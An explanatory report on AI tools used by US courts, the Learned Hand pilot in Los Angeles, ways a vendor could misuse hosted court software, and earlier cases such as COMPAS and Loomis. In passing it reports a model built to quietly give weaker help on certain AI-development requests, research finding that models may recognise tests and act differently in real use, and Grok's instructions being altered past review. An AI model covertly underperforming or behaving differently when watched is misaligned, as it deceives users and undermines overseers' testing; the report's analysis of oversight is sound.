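# Who Supervises the AI Systems Used in Courts: Unified Oversight and the Risk of Abuse by Vendors

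## Which AI tools courts use and who controls them

Court AI is any artificial-intelligence system that a court or judge uses to handle cases or run the court, including software that transcribes hearings and software that drafts rulings. The term excludes the tools lawyers use to write their filings and AI material that a party offers as evidence. Some American courts have consulted statistical risk scores about defendants for years. The newer systems use large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, which learn from enormous amounts of text to produce text of their own.

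Much of this software comes from vendors, the private companies that build, host or maintain systems for courts. A system is proprietary when its code, model, data or settings belong to the vendor, which may then keep them secret. This secrecy is hard to reconcile with the expectation that courts give their reasons openly. Courts also depend on judicial independence, the freedom of judges to decide cases without pressure from government, companies or other judges. Whoever checks a court's software needs enough power to catch a vendor's mistakes or abuse, but not so much that they can use it to pressure judges. The United States has thousands of separate federal, state and local courts, many of which choose their own tools, and it is often unclear who checks those tools.

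### From the calendar to the ruling

The main uses differ a great deal in how close they come to deciding a case. Roughly in order, from the furthest to the nearest:

1. Scheduling software proposes dates and courtrooms. Hardly anyone uses AI for this yet: 2% of the 116 state-court judges and staff in the survey behind Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026), although many of them named scheduling as a drain on their time.
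2. Transcription and translation software produces the words that everyone else in the case then works from.
3. Research tools pick out the statutes and earlier decisions that the judge looks at.
4. Summaries stand in for filings that the judge may not have time to read in full.
5. Risk scores estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or to miss a court date, and the judge has the number at hand when deciding on bail or a sentence. COMPAS, a commercial product, is the best-known example.
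6. Draft rulings contain the result itself, with reasons, in a form the judge can adopt.

Parts of this order are debatable. It places transcription and translation low, and *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) reports that the New York court system's interim AI policy likewise treats them as "ancillary" tools, less sensitive than those for drafting. That usually seems right, but an appeals court works from the transcript, so an error there can survive every later check. Risk scores could arguably go last, because a judge can compare a draft with the case file line by line but can't check a bare number that way.

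### One ruling in Los Angeles

The Superior Court of Los Angeles County is the largest trial court in the United States, with nearly 600 judicial officers and about 1.2 million new cases a year. In February 2026 it began testing Learned Hand, an AI tool from a start-up of the same name. Shlomo Klapper, a former federal law clerk, founded the company in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*, half a dozen civil judges received access under a contract that costs a little over $300,000 and runs into early 2027.

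When one side moves for summary judgment, for example, it asks the judge to decide the case without a trial. The judge or a research attorney uploads the papers, often hundreds of pages, and can add samples of the judge's own writing. Learned Hand promised in its joint announcement with the court that the tool would return an organised record, legal research, an analysis and a draft, with links to the source material in the case file. A further step, called Deep Verify, compares each sentence of the draft with the authorities it cites. The result is a draft tentative ruling, the provisional decision that California judges often give the parties before a hearing. The judge must review and edit the draft before adopting it.

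The Los Angeles Times mentions an independent review before publication, but the only reviewer it describes is the judge whom the draft is meant to help. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, objected that whoever writes the first tentative ruling pulls the judge towards it. A judge outside the pilot likewise complained that even a rejected draft becomes the reference point. The court replies that research attorneys have always summarised and drafted for judges, which is a fair point, since a clerk's draft anchors a judge too. But a clerk influences one judge or a few, while a single tool with a consistent slant could bias rulings in the same direction in every courtroom that uses it.

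The parties may never find out that a judge used AI in their case. State rules ask judges to consider disclosing their use of generative AI but do not require it, and the court's own policy requires disclosure only when AI wrote the whole document. Mihalovich and Johnson, in *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk*, a May 2026 investigation for the news site CalMatters, obtained the contract and asked whether litigants knew, but the court would not say. Its spokesperson told them that judges test the tool on motions they have already decided, away from live cases, and that real implementation was months if not years off. That is hard to reconcile with the contract, which allows testing on live cases, and with what court officials told the press in March about how judges would adopt the tool's drafts as tentative rulings.

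The contract also covers more than civil motions. It includes a roadmap for testing the tool in the criminal, family and probate divisions, and names motions to suppress evidence and requests for relief after a conviction. At a luncheon in March, two judges who lead the criminal branch told colleagues that the tool might one day help with petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. One judge who was there said it could produce tentative decisions on whether a petition goes forward. Klapper and the court's executive officer, David Slayton, denied any such plan, but a spokesperson later confirmed that the contract would permit it. Slayton promised quarterly evaluations before any expansion. The court said it holds the tool to the standards it expects of law clerks and research attorneys: accurate research, sound analysis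 and neutral writing. As of May, the company said it tested for bias and accuracy but had published no results.

Most of the information about Learned Hand's reach outside Los Angeles comes from the company itself. Stanford Law School's *Shlomo Klapper*, a conference biography, lists the Michigan Supreme Court and courts in ten states serving more than 20 million people. The Michigan court has confirmed that it has used the tool since the summer of 2025 to review applications for permission to appeal. According to National Law Review's *The Michigan Supreme Court Contracts with Learned Hand for Purpose-Built Judicial AI*, a company press release, the court's staff compared the tool's output with the court's own work on past cases before signing. In Riverside County, California, seven civil and probate attorneys use it under a $10,000 trial agreement, mainly for research memos and not for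 tentative rulings. Klapper had proposed that Riverside start with a common civil motion and then "expand quickly once we earn our stripes".

Around the end of September 2026, some seven months into the Los Angeles court's pilot, Law360 Pulse's *Legal AI Co. Clio Acquires Judiciary-Focused Learned Hand* reported Learned Hand's sale to Clio, a legal-software business making its first move into the judiciary. Learned Hand had advertised itself in the Los Angeles announcement as the only AI company built exclusively for the judiciary. Clio says it has worked on court problems "from the law firm side for years". Pablo Arredondo, who runs the new courts business, said in a Clio statement that building for courts "requires a fundamentally different standard", with judicial independence in the foundations. Perhaps Clio will hold to that, but it also sells to lawyers who may argue before the same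 judges, whereas Learned Hand had only courts as customers when the Los Angeles court chose it.

### Who can see what, and who can change it

Two parties usually stand between the company that trains a language model and the judge who adopts a ruling: the vendor that builds an application on the model, and the court office that buys or approves the application. Learned Hand, for example, combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For a hosted tool of this kind, knowledge and power are typically divided as follows.

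| Link | What it can usually see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How it trained the model; whatever text the application sends, within the limits of the contract | The model itself, and the date on which an old version goes out of service |
| Vendor | Its own instructions to the models, its legal sources and its error logs; often the case papers too | Which model does which step, the instructions, the sources, the checks on drafts |
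| Court technology office | The contract, the vendor's answers to its questions, sample outputs | Which tools the court allows, who has access, whether to stop |
| Judge | The case file and the finished draft with its links | The wording and result of the ruling |

The judge answers for the ruling but has the least access to the software behind it. A judge who follows a link to a source can discover that a cited case does not exist or does not support the sentence. Williams, who works at a New York appeals court, distinguishes such errors from omissions, such as a controlling precedent that the tool missed. Nothing on the page reveals an omission, so the judge can find it only by redoing the research that the tool was supposed to save. Klapper describes the product as a "closed universe" that draws only on verified legal authorities and guidance from the court. This should reduce invented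 cases, but it also means that the vendor's choice of material determines what the judge can find in the product.

A vendor that hosts a system can change any of its settings without telling the court, a practice known as a silent update. The judge would notice only if the drafts began to look different.

Court technology offices are best placed to ask about this, but their remit can be narrow. In New York, the Division of Technology and Court Research controls which AI tools the state's judges and court employees may use. According to Williams, its approval means that a product is technologically safe, not that it suits any particular task. In Los Angeles, Judge Samantha Jessner, who chairs the court's technology advisory committee, told Mihalovich and Johnson that until recently she had not known the tool might be used beyond civil cases. She explained that judges stay out of contract negotiations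 for ethical reasons. That rule protects judges from vendors, but in this case it also left the judge in the best position to object unaware of what the court had bought.

### Built, bought, or on a judge's own account

A court can also build a system instead of buying one, as Brazil's Supreme Federal Tribunal did with a university partner for VICTOR, a program that sorts appeals. The court then takes the vendor's place in the table, though it still depends on the developer if it builds on a commercial language model. An individual judge can also open an account with ChatGPT or a similar service, in which case there is no contract, no approval, no involvement by the technology office and no record that the court could inspect later. Daniel Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, call the present choices an "unsatisfactory menu" and propose a secure testing environment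 under the judiciary's own control.

The best figures on how many judges use AI come from the federal courts. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey emailed in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. Of these, 112 replied (22.3%). More than 60% of the respondents had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 38.4% had used none of the listed tools. Linna said in Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) that he knew of no earlier survey with a random sample of federal judges. Because judges chose whether to reply, those with strong feelings about AI, or nothing to hide, may be overrepresented. Only six appeals judges replied, too few to conclude anything about them. The survey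 is also a year old, and use has probably grown since.

Thirty per cent of the judges used AI for legal research, 15.5% used it to review documents, and only 1.8% (two people) used it to draft documents filed in cases. The most common tool was Westlaw's AI research service (38.4%), which a court would normally license. ChatGPT came next at 28.6%, but that figure does not separate court accounts from private ones. Fifteen judges who had ticked at least one tool later said they did not use AI in their work. Jaitley and colleagues attribute this to mistakes or infrequent use. Judges may also disagree about what counts as using AI, which would be a problem for any supervisor who relies on them to report their own use.

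Some written comments describe uses of AI that no office could have approved. One judge looks at Gemini's answer when it appears in a Google search. Another doesn't use AI but receives research from a spouse who does. Several did not know whether their staff used it. One judge's law clerk finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write its own version. Ten of the eleven cases cited in the tool's version were fake. Rules on AI use vary between chambers. A third of the judges permit or encourage AI among their staff, 20.4% forbid it, 17.6% discourage it without a ban, and 24.1% have no official policy.

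State courts seem to lean further towards tools that individuals pick for themselves. In a survey by the Thomson Reuters Institute and the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a nonprofit that advises courts, the great majority of respondents already used AI in some way, mostly public services such as ChatGPT. Only a little over 10% said their court had integrated AI into its operations, so much of the AI use in those courts probably happens outside any system the court chose. The 116 respondents included clerks, administrators and technology staff as well as judges, so the results are not directly comparable with the federal ones. Thomson Reuters also sells AI tools to courts, and a finding that courts lag behind could help its sales.

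NCSC's *Judicial use of generative AI* draws on hour-long interviews with 13 state and federal judges in ten states in late 2025. These early adopters kept mostly to lower-risk tasks, and several treated the software like a judicial intern, asking it only questions whose general answer they already knew, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*. Other judges have been less cautious. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reported that by March 2026 federal judges were trying AI on jury instructions, procedural histories and questions for hearings. Anthony Porcelli, a magistrate judge in Florida, had used a tool during a hearing to research a point that came up.

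### Supervising the ruling and supervising the system

When a losing party appeals, a higher court reviews the decision on the record of that case and can overturn a wrong result, whatever produced it. But an appeal deals with one case, and it starts only when a party complains. The higher court would not normally ask which version of a model produced a draft ruling, or whether the same fault affected many other rulings that month. If nobody disclosed the tool, the party has no reason to raise it.

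Supervising the system is a separate job that requires someone to examine the software across many cases, before a court adopts it and while the court uses it, with the power to limit it or shut it off. A supervising body is the institution that sets standards for court AI and can check or stop its use. Under unified supervision, one such body has authority over the AI of all courts in a jurisdiction, instead of each court overseeing its own.

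California's Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, told them to adopt a policy before using generative AI, and a majority of the superior courts now have one. But each court still picks and tests its own tools, so Los Angeles and Riverside came to run separate trials of the same product, on different terms and with different limits on drafting. New York is closer to unified supervision, since one policy binds every judge and court employee and one office approves the tools. But that office does not certify that an approved tool is good at any particular task, and Williams finds that judges there have to improvise their own tests.

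## How a vendor could misuse a system it runs for a court

A vendor that hosts a court's software can edit its instructions, read the papers that pass through it and switch it off. The vendor needs these powers to run the service, and misuse means using them to benefit someone other than the court. There seems to be no public case of a vendor deliberately doing this with a court's language-model tool, so most of the dangers are hypothetical for now. But there is good evidence that a few people can change a hosted model overnight, and that its users may find out late or only by chance.

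### How few people it takes

The best-documented example is Grok, a chatbot that answers users on the social network X. Like most hosted chatbots, Grok works from a system prompt, standing instructions that its maker, xAI, places before every conversation. In February 2025, Grok briefly suppressed sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's owner, and President Trump of spreading misinformation. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had altered the prompt without approval.

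At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody altered Grok again. It began answering unrelated questions, such as one about a baseball player's salary, with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said in a statement, which VentureBeat reprinted, that an unauthorised change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had circumvented the company's review process. It did not name the person responsible or explain how they got round the review. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, tighten the review and staff a monitoring team around the clock. The remarks stopped within hours, and someone then deleted many of them, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported.

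Less than two months later, Grok was posting antisemitic remarks. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said that an update to code upstream of the chatbot had restored obsolete instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI traced the behaviour to three lines of text, which the programmer Willison (2025) quotes on his blog. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line does not appear in the history of the prompts xAI had published before then. The openness xAI promised in May therefore had not covered the instructions that caused the July posts.

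xAI put those episodes down to staff or accident, but Musk also steered the chatbot openly. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, he said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his own concerns, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). The New York Times measured the drift. Its reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under the prompts that xAI had used at different dates, a method described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, as FlowingData (2025) notes. Rewriting a prompt is evidently a crude way to steer a model. The test also depended on the old prompts, without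 which the reporters could not have recreated the earlier versions.

Grok is an extreme case, a consumer chatbot whose owner openly holds strong political views. Anthropic, one of the developers whose models Learned Hand combines, markets itself as cautious, but in June 2026 it too released a model with a hidden limit. The 319-page system card for Claude Fable 5, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, disclosed that the model would deliberately give weaker help with cutting-edge AI development and that users would not see this. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic imposed it for safety reasons, to avoid speeding up rival developers who might lack safeguards. Researchers called it sabotage. The company apologised the day after the release, and according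 to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026), it now sends such requests to another of its models and shows users the switch.

Nothing suggests that this limit affected a court. But it shows that a developer can recognise one kind of request and quietly return worse work. Users learned of the limit only because Anthropic had documented it.

### The forms of misuse

The last column of this table concerns AI tools built on language models.

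| Form | Access it takes | Who gains | What the judge would notice | Where it would show | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted outputs | Editing the instructions, legal sources or model | A litigant, a customer of the vendor, a government | Probably nothing in any one case | Prompt history; an archive of outputs | Hypothetical in courts; happened with Grok |
| Hidden defects | Error logs and customers' complaints | The vendor | One odd error that looks isolated | The same logs; other courts' complaints | Hypothetical |
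| Silent updates made to the court's cost | Ordinary control of the service | The vendor, through lower running costs | Perhaps a change of style or length | A dated list of versions | Hypothetical in courts; users of other hosted tools have complained of it |
| Reuse of court data | Filings, drafts and judges' edits | The vendor and litigants who buy from it | Nothing | The vendor's storage and training records | Hypothetical |
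| Exploited lock-in | Power to set the price or end the service | The vendor | Nothing, until the tool stops | Invoices, notices, correspondence | Hypothetical |
| Insider | An employee's editing rights | The employee, or whoever pays them | As for tilted outputs | A log of changes with names | Hypothetical in courts; happened at xAI, by its own account |
| Intruder | A stolen account | A litigant, criminals, a foreign state | As for tilted outputs, or nothing if they only copy papers | Access logs | Hypothetical |
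| State order | Legal power over the vendor | The government, often a party itself | A withdrawal at once; a secret change, nothing | The order, if the vendor may publish it | Ordered withdrawal has happened to a developer; an ordered tilt is hypothetical |

### Tilted outputs, and the tenant's missing words

To favour one litigant, someone at the vendor would have to recognise the case, which is easy when the papers pass through the vendor's servers. Slanting a whole category of cases would be harder to trace to a motive. The vendor might favour the kind of client that buys its other products, or prosecutors if it depends on public contracts. It might also be a party to a case itself. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon in the summer of 2026, as Ghaffary and Eastland mention in passing in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. A judge who heard such a case with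 a tool built on Claude would be relying on one party's product, even if nobody had tampered with it.

Suppose a housing court buys a tool that summarizes each eviction file on one page. Someone at the vendor adds a harmless-sounding line to the tool's instructions, telling it to give priority to documented facts. Landlords usually file a lease, a rent ledger and copies of notices, while a tenant without a lawyer may file only a short handwritten answer about a broken boiler. In nearly every case, the summary now gives less space to the tenant. The vendor may have intended this because it also sells software to property managers, or it may never have thought about tenants, and the judge can't tell which from the summary.

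Suppose the tenant's side filled 45% of an average summary before the change and fills 37% after it. In a 500-word summary, the tenant loses 40 words, or about two sentences. The share also varies between cases, because some tenants write five pages and others two lines. If its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15 percentage points, a judge who reads the summaries one at a time will almost certainly miss the drop. But if 100 summaries from before the change are compared with 100 from after it, chance alone would typically move the difference between the two averages by only about 15 × √(2/100), or 2.1 points. The actual drop of 8 points is nearly four times that, so anyone who has the summaries and counts the words will find the tilt.

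The drop could still have an innocent cause, such as a run of cases in which tenants had little to say. The court could check by running the same files through the old and new versions, much as the New York Times did with Grok, if someone had kept the old instructions. Word counts are also a crude measure, because tenants' arguments do not always deserve half the summary, and the missing 40 words matter most when they contain the winning defence. In many American states, for example, a landlord who accepts rent after serving a notice may lose the right to rely on that notice. If the summary omits the payment, the tenant may lose the home as a result. A checker should therefore also count the defences that each summary omits.

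The tenants would see the ruling but never the summary, so they would not know to complain about it. Tests before purchase might not catch the problem either. Recent research, including Anthropic's, finds that models often show signs of recognising a test, sometimes without mentioning it, so they may behave differently in real use.

### Updates and defects that the vendor keeps to itself

Most silent updates are not misuse. Vendors fix bugs, close security holes and replace models that developers retire, and courts want much of this done quickly. An update becomes misuse when the vendor knows that it makes the results worse, or different in a way the court would care about, and doesn't tell the court. The most likely motive is cost, since a smaller model is cheaper to run and the court pays the same fee. Earlier in 2026, according to Goldman, developers complained that Anthropic had quietly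 changed Claude Code, its programming tool, and made it worse. Programmers notice such changes because their code stops working, but a court gets no similar signal when the system's account of a motion for summary judgment is slightly worse.

Updates also make earlier tests less useful. The Michigan Supreme Court's trial of Learned Hand on past cases is good evidence about the version its staff tried, but weaker evidence about the version running today. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) proposes that government agencies go through a fresh procedure when updating a system amounts to amending the rule the system applies, and that a dossier document each system's versions. The proposal is not about courts, but a dated list of versions would let someone match each ruling to the software used for it. It would be hard to decide which changes count. Three lines of instructions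 were enough to change Grok's behaviour, so a rule that covered only new models would miss many changes that matter.

A vendor could also conceal defects, since it usually learns of them first. It sees the error logs and hears from every court it serves, while a judge sees one strange result and may blame a bad scan. If a vendor discovers that its tool drops footnotes from long filings, telling its customers would raise questions about past rulings and perhaps lower the company's price if it is up for sale. The vendor can avoid both by saying nothing, at least until someone else finds the defect.

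Some developers publish unflattering results. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 reports that the new model's responses had worsened in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Learned Hand had published none as of May. That doesn't indicate a hidden defect, but a court would need to see the results to rule one out.

### What court papers are worth

A hosted tool needs the filings to draft a ruling, and these may include sealed material. It may also hold samples of the judge's writing, the judge's edits and drafts that never became rulings. A vendor could use this material to build a product that predicts how a particular judge responds to a particular argument. Law firms would pay for it, and their clients would in effect gain access to the judge's private deliberations. There is no sign that Clio, which now has both lawyers and courts as customers, has done or plans anything of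 the kind. A vendor might find it easier to justify using court papers to improve its general product, a milder misuse that outsiders would find very hard to prove.

The data may also reach companies other than the vendor. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) draws on interviews with public defenders, the lawyers the state provides for defendants who cannot afford one. They regarded specialist legal AI services as more secure than open platforms like ChatGPT. But many such services may run on models hosted by a company like Microsoft or OpenAI, and the paper warns that it is then unclear whether the data is sealed off from outside access.

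Data retention terms can change when a vendor switches models. Anthropic stores prompts and answers from Fable 5 for up to 30 days, and for up to two years if its systems flag a violation, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. Microsoft had been using all the other Claude models on terms under which Anthropic kept nothing, and it restricted Fable 5 internally. Anthropic says it needs the data to study attempts to get around its safeguards, and storing data is different from training on it. Microsoft was watching the terms and could easily do without the model, but a county court whose vendor switches models might never learn that another company now stores its sealed filings for up to 30 days.

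### Raising the price, or leaving

A vendor can gain power over a court without any tampering if the court becomes locked in, meaning that leaving the vendor would be slow or costly. If the whole Los Angeles court came to rely on the tool in its pilot and left research-attorney posts vacant as a result, the vendor could ask for a much higher price at renewal, and the court would have to pay or let its backlog grow. A vendor could also hint that it might leave if the court insisted on an audit. This may be the worse abuse, because the vendor would escape supervision as well as gain money. Judges would probably not hear about the price demand or the threat, since the correspondence goes to administrators.

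### When the vendor is only the route

A vendor's employee might misuse the system to help a relative in a custody case, or in return for money from a litigant. The vendor's own controls are the main protection against this, and xAI says at least one person got past its controls in May 2025. That account is convenient for xAI because it blames a rogue individual rather than the company, but if it is true, it is the more worrying version for customers. An insider does not need bad intentions to bypass controls. In a post that Willison reproduces, Babuschkin said one employee had pushed a prompt change "that they thought would help" without asking anyone.

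An intruder who takes over such an employee's account gains the same access to every court the vendor serves. Stealing draft rulings may be more profitable than altering them, because a draft decision in a large commercial case is worth a great deal to traders before the court publishes it. Copying a draft also leaves it unchanged, so the judge would see nothing wrong.

A government can give the vendor an order. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from that model and its sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specifics of the national-security concern. The company publicly disagreed but complied by disabling both models for all customers. Ghaffary and Eastland report that the department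 lifted its restrictions on 30 June, with access due to return the next day. The shutdown frustrated cybersecurity and technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Anthropic's other models kept working, so the vendor of a court tool could have moved to one of them within hours, which would have been a silent update if the vendor did not tell the court.

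The International Criminal Court in The Hague, which tries people for war crimes and similar offences, may have had a comparable experience with email. President Trump sanctioned its prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, and Khan then lost access to his Microsoft account and moved to a Swiss provider, according to the JusticeInfo article *Life under sanctions*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped serving the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*, so it remains disputed who disconnected Khan. Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions* reports that the court is replacing Microsoft's software with openDesk, an open-source package.

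A government might order a vendor to hand over draft rulings or adjust its outputs, and forbid it to tell anyone. This is hypothetical, but the government is a party to every criminal prosecution and many civil suits, so it has more at stake in the courts than almost any other litigant. People notice when a service stops, and Anthropic could publish the June order the same day, but a court whose vendor was under a secrecy order would have to discover the interference by itself.

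### Whether reputation, contract and liability are enough

A vendor that sells only to courts has strong reasons not to tilt rulings, because it could lose every customer over one proven case and would rarely earn much by favouring a litigant. Deliberate tilting by the company itself is therefore probably among the least likely forms of misuse. These reasons are somewhat weaker when courts are a small part of a larger business, as they now are for Learned Hand's owner.

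Fear of exposure deters a calculating vendor only when the chance of discovery, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds the gain from misuse. If a scandal would cost the vendor $50 million but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking, the expected loss is $50,000. The chance may well be that small when a vendor reuses court data or slightly biases the system's output. The court would certainly notice a steep price rise, but the penalty would be small because the court cannot easily leave the vendor.

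The Fable 5 episode is good evidence that reputational pressure can work, since Anthropic reversed itself within about a day. But Anthropic had published the policy itself, so critics did not have to uncover it. xAI's record is less encouraging, because the embarrassment of May 2025 did not prevent the failure in July, though courts would presumably be less forgiving customers.

Contracts can forbid every form of misuse in the table, but the court has to discover a breach before it can act on it. Liability also depends on someone discovering the misuse. Few tenants who lost their homes would learn that a tool had summarised their files. A tenant who did would still have to show that the summary underplayed her answer, and then persuade a court that the judge, who had the whole file, would have ruled differently with a fair summary.

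Reputation also does little to restrain people who don't bear the company's losses, such as a bribed employee or an intruder. The cheapest protection against them, and against a careless vendor, is probably for the court to keep its own copy of every output, with the date and version, on a server the vendor cannot edit. Outputs can disappear, as the Grok replies did in May 2025, and vendors can change what they have published. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage on hidden limits in Fable 5's system card and noted the change in the changelog, and readers can still find the original wording because Willison (2026) had copied it.

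## What has gone wrong with privately supplied court software

Private companies supplied courts with software long before language models arrived, and some of it has gone wrong. The documented cases involve a secret formula, suspected defects, a data breach and a break-in. Most of the software was not AI, but the cases show how people discover faults in a vendor's product and how long that takes.

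| Case | Kind of fault | AI or ordinary software | Who controlled it | Who brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS risk scores, United States | Secrecy; suspected defects | A statistical formula, at the simple end of what people call AI | Northpointe kept the formula; in Wisconsin, the corrections department chose the tool | A defendant, journalists, academics |
| JAVS courtroom recordings, 2024 | Outside compromise | Ordinary | The vendor, then also an intruder | A security company |
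| Australian court transcripts, 2025–26 | Data breach | A transcription service; no evidence that AI handled the files | The vendor and a subcontractor in India | The vendor's staff, then a broadcaster |
| Email at the International Criminal Court, 2025 | Disputed loss of service | Ordinary | Microsoft | Press reports |

### Eric Loomis and the secret formula

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and using a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report that included an assessment from COMPAS, software that Northpointe had designed to help corrections staff place offenders and plan their treatment. It compares a person's record and interview answers with data about other offenders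 and produces scores from one to ten.

Loomis scored high on all three risk scales. The background report carried a caution that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor still cited them as sentencing factors, and the judge listed them among his reasons for ruling out probation. Loomis received six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

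Loomis could see three bars on a chart and a list of 21 questions with the answers, such as how many times the police had arrested him (12). Neither he nor the judge could see how the software weighed the answers, because Northpointe treated that as a trade secret. David Thompson, an expert witness for Loomis, pointed out that the court did not know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California. The two sides also disagreed about how the software used a defendant's sex. Loomis said it counted sex as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men, and neither could prove it.

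Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, which includes the right to a sentence based on accurate information. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against him without dissent in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the 21 answers and argue that other facts showed the score to be wrong, and that the judge had seen nothing he had not. That is true, but checking the answers protects a defendant only against errors in them. If the formula gave one answer twice the weight it deserved, the score could be wrong even though all 21 answers were correct, and he would have no way to find out.

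The court did limit what judges may do with the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. A judge who considers a score must also name other factors that independently support the sentence. In addition, every background report with a COMPAS assessment must now carry a written warning with five points:

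- The company has invoked its proprietary rights to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk.
- The software compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
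- Northpointe developed the tool for the corrections department, not for sentencing.

In Loomis, the Wisconsin Supreme Court expected officials to update its list of warnings about risk scores, for example once a Wisconsin study was completed. It could have banned the scores from sentencing, as some judiciaries have since done with risk scoring, or made their use conditional on disclosure. Instead, it required that judges be warned that the formula is secret, but gave no guidance on how far to discount a score for that reason. There is some reason to doubt that warnings work. The judge who sentenced Loomis had the corrections department's caution in front of him and still mentioned the score when he refused probation. He later said he would have passed the same sentence without it, and the Supreme Court accepted this.

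Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused it over her objection. The company would hardly have been neutral, and it might still have withheld the weights. But the court decided how judges may use COMPAS without hearing from the only party that could explain it.

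Northpointe, now called equivant, presented the Loomis ruling as a victory. Its document *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* is subtitled "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing", though it also quotes the condition that judges observe the limits. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to check government algorithms. He concludes that people mostly cannot do this reliably, and that such policies give false security and let vendors and agencies avoid accountability. The Loomis ruling fits that pattern fairly well, because it made judges responsible for handling the score with care and did not require Northpointe to change or reveal anything.

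### The dispute over race

Seven weeks before the Wisconsin ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Florida's open-records law let the reporters obtain the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. According to *Machine Bias*, Northpointe shared the basics of its formula with the reporters but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary, so they tested the scores against defendants' later criminal records.

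The figures below cover 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants. They come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* or are calculated from its counts. "Flagged" means a medium or high score (five or above). ProPublica counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged | 59% | 35% |
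| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on the third and fourth rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been scored as higher risk, and white defendants who reoffended were far more likely than black ones to have been scored as lower risk. Northpointe replied that the test was unbiased because it was about equally accurate for both groups, as in the last row, where a flag means nearly the same for black and white defendants. ProPublica answered that this may satisfy the judges who use the product, but looks very different to the people it wrongly labels as future criminals.

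Both sides had their numbers broadly right, and simple arithmetic shows why. Let *r* be the share of a group who reoffend, *c* the share of those reoffenders whom the tool flags, and *v* the share of flagged people who do reoffend. Out of 100 people, the tool correctly flags 100 × *r* × *c*. Each correct flag comes with (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong ones on average, and the wrong flags all fall on the 100 × (1 − *r*) people who do not reoffend. The share of those people who receive a wrong flag is therefore

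*r*/(1 − *r*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*.

Suppose a tool performed identically for both groups on the other two measures, catching 60% of reoffenders and being right about 60% of the people it flags. With the reoffending rates in the table, it would still wrongly flag about 42% of the black defendants who did not reoffend and 26% of the white ones. That 16-point gap is most of the 21-point gap ProPublica found. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on such tools, that except in highly unusual cases, no model can satisfy every measure of fairness at once unless the groups reoffend at the same rate.

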